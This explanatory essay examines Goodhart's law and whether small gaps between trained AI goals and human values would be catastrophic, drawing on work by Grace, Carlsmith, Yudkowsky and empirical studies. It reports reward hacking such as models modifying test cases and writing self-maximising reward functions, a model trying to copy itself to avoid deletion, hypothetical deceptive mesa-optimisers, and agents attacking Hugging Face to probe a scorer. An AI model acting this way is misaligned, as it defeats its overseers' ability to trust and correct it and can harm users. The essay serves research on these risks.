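# Goodhart arguments and the distance between trained AI goals and human values

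## The argument and the terms it uses

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it over a very large number of small steps until its behaviour scores well on some measure. No measure captures exactly what the developers want, so the finished system tends to pursue something a little different. AI safety researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some think that a small error in the goal of a very capable system would mean losing nearly everything people care about. They rely on Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics that measures stop working once people use them as targets. Others answer that people's values also differ, and that an AI system whose values fall within the ordinary human range would not necessarily be a worse holder of power than some other person.

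In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace framed the disagreement as a question about a quantity. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.) Suppose developers train a system towards human goals, and it ends up with goals that are merely close to them. Grace calls the distance d. Hardly anyone expects d to be zero, so if safety doesn't require zero, the question is whether d is small enough. Grace objects that people who make the usual case for catastrophe skip this question and infer catastrophe from imperfect alignment alone. Nobody has yet said how to measure d, and Grace cautions that goals can differ in many respects at once, and that the tolerable error might be large in one respect and zero in another.

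### The pessimistic argument and its rival

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Behind it he finds an older and more general worry, that an AI system's motivations have to be exactly right. With the step about optimisation written out separately, the general argument has four premises:

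1. Training leaves an error: the goal that the system ends up with differs at least slightly from the one its makers intended.
2. A capable system optimises hard for the goal that training left it with.
3. Hard optimisation for a slightly wrong goal destroys most of the value there is to be had, as judged by the right goal.
4. The system is able to impose its choice on everybody else.

If all four hold, the future loses most of its value.

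The first premise is easy to establish. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Strictly speaking, the system is misaligned, and it would be surprising if any system were not misaligned by that standard, but such a small error is no cause for alarm. Thorstad thinks that predicting disaster requires a much worse kind of error, such as a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of people losing control of their future, or one that values something else so much that enough of it outweighs that harm.

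Premise 3 is meant to make the argument work without the worse kind of error. Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile says, in effect, that errors the size of the one in the green-tea example are enough if the optimisation is strong enough. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, with premise 2 supplying the strong optimisation. Premise 4 is about power. In Grace's outline of the standard case, AI systems could gain power suddenly, through superior technology or rapid self-improvement, or gradually, by accumulating resources until they control most of them. Without premise 4, a wrong goal can still do damage, but people are around to notice and correct it.

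Critics object to different parts of the argument. Carlsmith accepts premise 3 for systems that pursue long-term outcomes, but denies that developers should build such systems. He would settle for systems that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize control, and he thinks this target leaves much more room for error. Grace doubts premise 3 and also suspects that d may be very small.

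The rival argument starts from her observation that human values occupy a region rather than a point. If d is no larger than the differences among people, a future controlled by AI would be no worse in expectation, by a given person's values, than a future controlled by other people. This argument measures the loss against the future that person would probably have got anyway, whereas Premise 3 uses the best future available.

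If slight errors in values ruin everything, then other people's slightly different values might ruin everything too, and AI would be one more instance of an old problem. Anyone who finds that absurd has to weaken premise 3 or name something that people share and a trained system would lack.

### Goals, signals and proxies

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For example, someone looking for a flat might use a rough utility function to score each one out of 100, weighing light, quiet, rent and the journey to work. An ideal utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score, given its beliefs about the world.

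The intended goal is what the designers, or people in general, want a system to pursue. The training signal is the reward, ratings or examples they use to shape it. The trained goal is what the finished system tends to pursue. For example, a dog owner wants her dog to stay off the sofa at all times (the intended goal) and scolds it whenever she catches it there (the training signal). After a month, the dog stays off the sofa while she is home but sleeps on it when she is out. That tendency is the trained goal, and it matches neither the intended goal nor the training signal. If she installed a camera and scolded the dog through a loudspeaker, it might well climb up anyway, because it had learned to respond to her presence rather than to scolding.

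A proxy is any measure that someone optimises in place of the intended goal. For example, someone looking for a nice flat but with no time for visits might sort the listings by floor area. This works tolerably well on an ordinary list, since bigger flats tend to be nicer.

Regret is the value lost, by the intended goal, when somebody optimises another goal instead. Write U for the flat hunter's real utility function, x* for the best flat by that function, and x′ for the flat that the proxy picks out. Then

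regret = U(x*) − U(x′).

If the best flat scores 85 and the largest one, which overlooks a motorway, scores 60, the regret is 25. Floor area counts towards the regret only through U. In these terms, premise 3 is the claim that under hard optimisation the regret approaches everything that was at stake.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search favours high scores on the proxy. Picking the largest of five listings applies little pressure and probably yields a roomy flat. With fifty thousand listings, the pressure is much greater and the largest is probably a disused warehouse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple formal version, in which each state of the world s has a true value G(s) and a proxy value M(s). A regulator who cannot see G allows only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c, and raising c raises the pressure.

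### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets. Each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that banks had chosen as targets.

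At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that fit the case: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, based on limited observation and no deeper theory, and was surprised that others took it so seriously. The wording most people now know comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

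Goodhart later helped to express the joke mathematically. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, imagine a statistician who fits a scoring formula to honest data and then publishes it. People can now raise their scores by altering their own recorded characteristics, at some cost. Suppose a characteristic has weight β in the formula and shifting it by an amount a costs (c/2)a², where c now determines how steeply the cost rises. The shift adds βa to a person's score, so the best choice, net of cost, is a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, everybody shifts the characteristic by half a unit and gains one point, while their real prospects stay the same. Using the formula created this error, which was absent from the training data. For a given c, the error grows with the square of the weight, and people tamper most with the characteristics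 that mattered most in the honest data.

In the model, a statistician who knows the costs can calculate the inflation in advance and subtract it. This restores the formula's accuracy, though people still waste effort on tampering. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency that can be remedied in some settings.

In both of these cases other people react to the measure, but the pessimistic argument about AI doesn't require that. The warehouse, for example, was already among the fifty thousand listings, and a wide enough search by floor area was going to find it. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between the goal and its proxy to collapse, which covers both kinds of case.

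A collapse of that sort can still be fairly harmless. If the proxy equals the true goal plus bell-curve noise, selecting harder on the proxy still raises the goal on average, though by less than the proxy would lead the regulator to expect. The regulator is still better off than with no selection. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi point to formal work that separates the cases where optimising a proxy serves an unknown intended goal from those where it harms it. Goodhart's law alone therefore does not establish premise 3. A defender of the premise also needs to show what sort of error training leaves behind and how that error behaves at the extremes.

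### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of shaping a language model's behaviour, uses proxies at more than one stage. Developers begin with a base model, which has learned to continue text that people wrote. They have it produce several replies to the same request, and human raters mark which reply they prefer. The developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences as a numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce replies with higher scores. The intended goal might be honest and useful help. The raters' choices are a proxy for that goal, since a rater in a hurry may prefer a confident falsehood to a hedged truth. The reward model's score is in turn a proxy for the raters' choices.

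Developers usually put a brake on the last step. Rather than maximise the reward alone, they maximise

average reward − λ × KL divergence,

where λ sets the strength of the brake. KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in this case how far the tuned model's replies have moved from the base model's. To compute it, take each possible outcome, find the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights.

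Suppose that the base model ends half its replies with a question and half without, and that after tuning it ends 90% of them with a question. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

The figure would be zero if tuning had changed nothing. If the base model had asked a question in only one reply in a thousand, the same move to 90% would give a divergence of about 8.5 bits. If it had never asked questions, any move towards asking them would make the divergence infinite. The brake therefore keeps the tuned model close to behaviour the base model already shows with some frequency, much of which it learned from people.

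KL divergence compares two patterns of behaviour, whereas Grace's d compares two goals. The KL divergence would still be 0.53 bits if the two kinds of reply differed in whether they warned a patient about a dangerous drug.

### How far an AI system has a goal at all

This discussion of goals treats the system as a utility maximiser, but no real system is one, because exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical machine could perform. Grace calls things that push towards particular outcomes without consistently maximising anything pseudo-agents, and she counts people among them. She describes something like a spectrum, which starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat that also operates the windows, and much further along, a system that holds a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

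She thinks there may be many useful machines near the thermostat end. One could in principle build a household robot that reliably tidied the house using a huge stock of reflexes of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would not search for new ways to make houses tidy, and nothing would push it to become more consistent. Such a robot might have a badly wrong tendency and still never seek the extreme outcome in which that tendency does the most harm. To the extent that AI systems are like this, premise 2 fails, and the hard optimisation that premise 3 depends on is absent.

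They may not stay like this. Buyers want a system that can take an objective and work out the strategy alone, which favours the far end of the spectrum. But buyers cannot state an objective perfectly, and if small errors in the objective lead a maximiser to very bad results, they have reason to stop short of that end. There is also a theoretical argument that an inconsistent agent has reason to make itself more consistent. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it always makes the agent consistent. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears and prefer pears to apples. It could notice a conflict in how it values oranges, decide to value them the same as pears, and still have circular preferences. Grace concedes that such repairs probably succeed more often than they fail.

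In August 2022, Grace guessed that the AI systems of the day were closer to bundles of reflexes. Carlsmith, writing later, lists AI systems that have deceived people and resisted being shut down, which is more than a thermostat does. He also observes that they have mostly done so to finish the task at hand, or for some other purpose people can readily recognise, rather than for strange long-term aims. That puts them somewhere in the middle of the spectrum between reflexes and maximisers. Grace thinks the middle may be far enough to cause alarm, because in her view people are not very far along the spectrum and are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

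## How training produces goals that differ from the intended ones

Even a system in the middle of that spectrum has tendencies that work like goals, and they can go wrong at two points. Developers have to express the intended goal as a training signal, and that signal may reward the wrong things. The system may then learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward.

How the resulting error is distributed across situations matters as well as its average size. Two systems might each score a hundred kinds of situation out of 100 and be off by one point on average. The first is one point too high or too low on every kind, while the second is right on ninety-nine but gives full marks to a situation that is worth nothing. Someone who picks the top-scoring situation from the first system's list loses at most two points. Someone who picks from the second list gets the worthless situation,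 unless another situation also scores 100. Premise 3 therefore requires large errors concentrated in a few situations, and gets little support from small, scattered ones.

### From the intended goal to the training signal

Raters judge a reply or a plan by how good it looks to them. What looks good usually is good, so the ratings are a decent guide to quality.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to find out what an AI system knows, describes a case in which human ratings fail completely. An AI system hacks all the sensors people rely on, so people believe things are fine when they are not. Raters who see only the sensor readings give this situation the highest rating. A reward model trained on their ratings does the same, though it may still be right about nearly every ordinary situation.

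More ratings of the same kind would not remove the error. Suppose the hacked situation is worth 0 out of 10, but raters give it 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of n ratings has a standard error of 2/√n, which is 0.2 points for 100 ratings and 0.02 for 10,000. The extra ratings make the estimate of 9 more precise, but the true value is still 0. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted what people would say about any pair of outcomes would be unsafe to optimise, because people would sometimes be wrong.

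A different kind of data could help, such as a report from someone who inspected the result in person. But somebody has to know which cases to inspect, and a system much more capable than its raters may produce cases they would never think to check. Even if the system understands that people would object to the hack, developers still have to make it act on that understanding, and ratings only push it towards what the raters approve of.

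Milder cases have already occurred. In reward hacking, a system exploits a flaw in the training signal to score well without doing what the developers wanted. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (Taylor, Chua et al., 2025) gives two examples from OpenAI. During training, the company's o3-mini model learned to modify test cases instead of fixing bugs. OpenAI also had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that pleased users at the expense of accuracy. It is somewhat reassuring that people noticed both problems, but known examples can't include hacks that nobody detected.

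### From the training signal to the trained goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct training signal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic demonstration, using an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent received 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

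The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. The agent had learned to go right, presumably because that was easier.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. To tell it apart from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the path that the system takes. One averages over many possible goals the probability that an agent pursuing each goal would take that path. The other does the same for mechanical rules of behaviour that pursue nothing. If the reward is low and

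p(path | some agent) > p(path | some mechanical rule),

the goal has misgeneralised. They could calculate both sides in a small grid world. When a system went reliably to the place where its target used to be, the probability that it was an agent came out at 0.9999. For a system that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the figure was 0.07.

*CoinRun* (2023) gives success rates for a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since a player can run into the coin by accident on the way to the end. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

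When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an independent replication in which training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Even a hundred thousand levels with the coin at the far right cannot distinguish the intended goal of getting the coin from the goal of moving right, but a few levels with the coin elsewhere can. A maze game required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around it, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

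The remedy also requires someone to have thought of the two goals that need separating. In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, and the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not settled whether the goal was the colour or the shape, and it would have been hard to predict which the agent had learned.

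A third game shows that an agent can learn to pursue something that was only a means to the intended goal. The agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. The researchers compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

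In all these games, the error is invisible in the training levels and large wherever the two goals require different behavior. This is the concentrated kind of error, though in CoinRun it was easy to expose and mostly easy to fix.

### Reward need not become the goal

Training a system on reward does not necessarily make it want reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm lets the system act, calculates the reward, and adjusts the system so that actions that came before a high reward become more likely. The algorithm uses the reward to make this adjustment, but the system itself need not represent the reward, let alone aim for it. Similarly, the dog in the earlier example learned to respond to its owner's presence rather than to minimise scolding.

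In CoinRun, two networks trained on the same reward learned different things, and neither learned to value the coin. One network, the critic, estimated how much reward was coming, and the other, the actor, chose the moves. The critic's estimates were high near the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the actor reached it 114 times and went through every time, continuing to the right, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall.

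A flaw in the training signal therefore does not automatically become part of the trained goal. If a reward model would give the highest score to hacked sensors, that flaw has no effect until the system tries something similar and is rewarded, or learns from other cases that looking good is rewarded. For the same reason, a correct signal doesn't guarantee the right goal, so developers have to find out what the system learned.

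### Systems that hide their goals

An unintended goal is hardest to detect if the system is trying to hide it. Grace describes developers accidentally creating a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goal they want, so that they will release it and it can pursue a goal of its own. Such a system is called a misaligned mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that has itself learned to run an optimisation process, whose objective may differ from the one used in training.

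A sufficiently good pretender and an honest system would behave identically in training and earn the same reward on every example, so training could not favour one over the other. Extra data would help only if the pretender failed to recognise it as part of training. The pretender's real goal could be almost anything, so Grace concludes that d would probably be unacceptably large.

The CoinRun agent was not deceiving its trainers. It had no knowledge of being in training, and moving the coin exposed its goal at once. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that a goal can misgeneralise without it. Grace discusses deceptive systems as a hypothetical. Some of her critics think such systems are likely to be a serious problem unless developers take specific countermeasures, but admit they don't know how hard those countermeasures would be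 to find.

### Whether more data would be enough

Apart from deception, the only source of error Grace identifies is the finite number of training examples. With limited data, the learned function will fit the true one imperfectly, but the fit improves with more data. If developers avoid creating a deceptive system, she finds it plausible that d is very small. She also argues that if people learn their values largely from examples too, the differences among people's values come from a similar process and might be similar in size to d. She adds that developers could probably make training more accurate than upbringing if they wanted to.

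Critics reply that sample size may be a problem but is probably not the hardest one. They accept that a goal slightly off in every situation would do little harm, but they expect training to leave a different kind of error. Developers lack a signal that distinguishes a good situation from one that only looks good, and no number of ratings would provide one. The differences among people's values are also a poor guide to the size of such errors, because people with very different values would presumably all object to the hacked sensors if they knew what was going on.

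The critics seem to be right that the total amount of data is the wrong thing to count. The CoinRun result also depended on whether the levels could separate the two goals. Testing often reveals errors that come from having too few examples, so people can correct them before release, but an error that fools the raters is likely to get through the tests as well.

The reply shows that a training signal can have a large error in a few situations, but it is weaker on how often this happens. Experiments are needed to determine whether the systems developers actually train acquire goals with that kind of error.

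### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

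Emergent misalignment does not depend on training with code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a stronger effect from fine-tuning on wrong advice than on code. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than almost comically wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor. This makes the problem harder to prevent by reading through the training data, since reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

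The errors can be large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on harmful advice, using 168 prompts on other subjects. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after training on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

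The effect is also uneven. The model in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* went wrong most often on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to its training examples, and less often on questions about everyday relationships or its view of the world. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad yet uneven.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to predict which prompts would draw evil answers from a fine-tuned model. They recorded the model's internal activity on 822 prompts before fine-tuning and used it to calculate each prompt's distance from the centre of the training examples. After fine-tuning, prompts nearer the centre tended to draw more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of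 model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure probably overstates the relationship a little, because the researchers averaged the answers over groups of prompts and chose the layer of the network that gave the best fit. The same content also produced 52.5% less misalignment on average as code than as advice. The researchers regard these results as ordinary generalisation from the data, and reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona.

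If Li and colleagues are right, the error is concentrated around the bad examples and fades with distance, so a developer who knew which examples were bad would know roughly where to look for it.

Domingues and colleagues looked for concentration in another sense, by kind of behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. For each combination they left out items on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, their measure is

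Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the remaining room for deterioration that fine-tuning used up. A rise from 60% to 77%, for example, gives 0.17/0.40 = 0.425.

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, with no clear relation to model size. Google's Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079, but its figure for deception was 0.425, while none of the other seven behaviours exceeded 0.07. In Mistral's Ministral-3-14B, most of the eight behaviours became much worse, but the model also lost some of its general ability, which may explain part of the change. Deception, whose rate was already high, rose in every model, though negligibly in one.

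A low average can therefore hide a large error in one respect, as in the example of the two scoring systems. The lowest result also calls for caution, because the model that showed almost no change has an unusual architecture and the fine-tuning method left much of the model untouched.

Some of the smaller effects in this literature may mean less than they seem. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on harmless material. Models trained on odd aesthetic preferences gave misaligned responses in 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%), and models trained on scatological preferences did so in 47 of 1,039 (4.5%). Other researchers had reported 4.0% for models trained on deliberately misaligned code, so a rate of a few per cent is poor evidence that a model has learned something bad from bad data. This objection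 has less force against the larger effects. Domingues and colleagues trained comparison models on good answers to the same prompts, and those models hardly changed.

All of these researchers deliberately chose unusual training data. Their results show how far an error can spread once it is in the data, but provide little evidence about how often ordinary training would introduce one.

### Reward hacking that spreads

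Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point, because developers sometimes train on signals that a model can exploit. Taylor and colleagues wrote 1,073 short examples of it. In each, a user asks for something like an email or a simple function and says how they will evaluate the result, for example by counting polite phrases. The assistant produces poor work that scores well. The researchers removed any example in which the assistant lied or gave harmful advice.

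After fine-tuning on the remaining examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gamed evaluations in other ways. It preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write its own reward function, it wrote one that gave the maximum reward. It also encouraged users to poison their husbands, and in some tests tried to copy itself to avoid deletion. Misaligned answers were generally less common than after training on insecure code or bad medical advice. Training on only the coding examples produced none of this wider misalignment.

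Taylor and colleagues had the model imitate finished examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning in Anthropic's own production environments, and found that models which learned to hack there went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with openly available models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report that the models hacked consistently but showed wider misalignment only inconsistently. Their most misaligned run had an overall misalignment rate of 14.8%, but most of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 71%. The rates on the other three tests they list for that run were between 3% and 10.5%. A larger model became less misaligned in the same setting.

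Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found even less spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied programming tasks with exploitable scoring and let them discover the exploits themselves. Both learned to hack reliably, and GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. But both scored about zero for misalignment on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The researchers then tried to provoke broader misalignment by telling the models during training that hacking was evil, but the models kept hacking and still showed none.

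The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight tendency to use them. A general drive for reward should have shown up fairly evenly wherever there was a score to game, but the models exploited tasks that resembled their training and often missed easy opportunities elsewhere. This fits the earlier point that reward can shape a system without becoming its goal. The researchers allow that longer or better training might have produced something more coherent. The models were capable of wider misalignment, since both developed it after fine-tuning on bad examples.

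Published results may also overstate how readily reward hacking leads to broad misalignment. A commenter on their post says that several earlier attempts to produce such misalignment through reinforcement learning failed and were never published.

In July 2026, agents more capable than the systems in these experiments attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. If so, the agents made one large error, which was to put a passing score ahead of the limits of their assignment.

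## Whether human value is fragile

Premise 3 comes from a thesis in Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system "with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. The thesis applies to whatever shapes the future, whether or not it is an AI system.

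### Values with one part missing

Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one piece. A mind without boredom finds the best experience available and replays it forever. Another knows which feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but puts no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

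A small calculation shows how leaving out boredom could cost so much. Suppose a mind has 1,000 days to fill and 1,000 different ways to spend a day, one worth 11 points and the rest worth 10. By human standards, each repeat of a day is worth half as much as the time before. The best plan is to live each kind of day once, for a total of 10,001 points. A mind without boredom lives the 11-point day a thousand times. By its own count it earns 11,000 points, but by human standards the total is

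11 + 5.5 + 2.75 + … < 22.

It has thrown away 99.8% of the value to gain what looks like one extra point a day.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not ever get bored, because human boredom is a particular mechanism that evolution happened to produce. Most possible maximisers would explore just enough to find a good option and then stick with it. Such a mind would not see its lack of boredom as a mistake, because it would judge by its own values.

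Yudkowsky would welcome an unfamiliar future, even a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks that wanting such variety is itself a human value, and that a future unconnected to human values would be dull, like a universe full of paperclips.

He also claims only that more than one possible omission is fatal, not that every omission is. He says the full defence would draw on three-quarters of the blog posts he had written by then. The essay itself mostly gives the conclusion and examples, which are all of one kind.

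### Complexity and fragility

People often confuse fragility with complexity. *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, defines complexity as high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that specified human values would be long. The entry quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These don't seem to reduce to one another. Fragility means that losing a small part of the specification ruins the result, just as getting one digit of a friend's ten-digit phone number wrong doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

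Neither complexity nor fragility implies the other. A random playlist of a thousand songs has no short description, but leaving out one song would hardly affect a party. The code 0000 has a very short description, but a lock set to it won't open if one digit is wrong.

The complexity of human values is mainly a problem for someone trying to write them down. A system can learn complicated things from examples without being given the rules, as language models learn grammar. Complexity alone doesn't show that small errors in learning would do much harm, though how much information a safe goal needs is a separate question.

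### Deletions and small errors

Grace objected in 2019, and again in 2022, that Yudkowsky's examples remove a component of value entirely rather than changing it slightly. They show that value can't survive without certain parts. She thought it odd to call this fragility, since it implies little about smaller errors, which are what she expects from a system trained on a lot of data.

The boredom calculation supports her view. If boredom is weakened rather than deleted, so that the mind counts a repeated day at 90% of its previous worth instead of 50%, a second 11-point day seems to be worth 9.9 points. That is less than the 10 points for a fresh day, so the mind picks the right plan and loses nothing. At 99%, it repeats its favourite day nine times and loses about 79 points out of 10,001. The loss rises to 9% of the total at 99.9%, and to 95% at 99.99%. Other numbers would move these thresholds,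 but in this case value is robust to fairly large errors, and most of it is lost only when boredom is almost gone.

Grace compares values to faces, which could also be called fragile because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Children who draw from memory do leave out noses, but image generators almost never do, although Grace once saw a computer-generated face made of neon green goo. She suspects that people formed their view of fragility around 2009, when the plan seemed closer to writing values down by hand, and didn't revise it after deep learning arrived.

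She also asked what a catastrophic near miss would look like in practice. Would the system have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction slightly more than joy? She couldn't describe a utility function that was close enough to a human one to come out of a lot of training and yet was disastrous. Those who argue that human value is fragile should have to describe one. The hacked sensors described earlier are a partial answer, since they would satisfy a system that valued how good things look.

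### The most face-like picture

Soares replied that he would take notice when the most face-like picture an AI system could find looked human. A face generator draws from the faces it has learned, so it mostly produces ordinary ones. An optimiser is more like someone who searches all possible pictures for the one a face detector scores highest, and that picture may look nothing like the faces in the training data. Similarly, a person who wants to write a superb essay isn't looking for the most typical one.

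Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, doubts that agents search in this way. Someone who wants a loving relationship doesn't look for whatever would most strongly set off her sense of being in one. She might be strongly drawn to such a plan if it occurred to her, but she doesn't want to search for one and probably won't come across one. Turner thinks an agent's values help determine which plans it considers, and they don't need to withstand a search for the plan that scores highest on them. Another commenter suspected that a picture tuned to a human brain's face-recognition circuits would look monstrous too, and people manage despite that.

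Turner may be right about what goes on inside an agent, but developers search for high-scoring outputs whenever they train a language model against a reward model, so it still matters how scorers behave when outputs are optimized against them.

Models that score pictures still fail badly when the search for a high-scoring picture is unrestricted. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) used CLIP, a family of models that measure how well a picture matches a caption. Adjusting the pixels directly typically produces a picture that gets a nearly perfect score but looks like noise. Fort and Whitaker got recognisable volcanoes and wintry streets in Cambridge when they instead built each picture as a sum of layers, with resolutions from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and added random shifts and noise during the search.

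CLIP reduces the 150,528 numbers in a picture to 512, so a great many pictures end up with almost the same 512 numbers. Some of these pictures are natural and some are noise, and which kind the search finds depends on the restriction. Even with the restriction, Fort and Whitaker had to penalise written text to keep the search from producing pictures with the caption written in them.

This gives both sides some support. CLIP evidently represents the look of a volcano well, even though its highest-scoring picture may be rubbish. But Fort and Whitaker already knew what natural pictures look like, so they could choose a suitable restriction. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for futures. The problem persists in newer work. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports that pictures optimised directly against one model transfer poorly to others, and uses Fort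 and Whitaker's method to get round this.

Reward models look better when there are few enough possible answers to score them all. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten openly available reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers had each model score every word and fragment in its vocabulary, about 128,000 to 256,000 in all. One model's top-scoring answers included "love", "wonder" and "hope", and another's included "freedom", "life" and "imagination". A person might give these answers, which supports Grace.

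The rest of the rankings were less reassuring. Both of those models ranked some words for minority groups among the worst answers, probably because such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe replies that reward models learn to reject. A few words, such as "depends", scored well both as the best thing ever and as the worst. One-word answers also leave little room for anything strange to appear.

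Longer answers give the search more to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical questions against a scoring rubric and checked it with an independent score on unfamiliar questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the independent score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. The rubric score kept rising to 72%, and by step 600 the gap was 44 points. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, reports a sharper decline. Of 320 test questions, the model got 141 wrong after training that it had got right before, and only 4 right that it had got wrong before. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and much more legalese.

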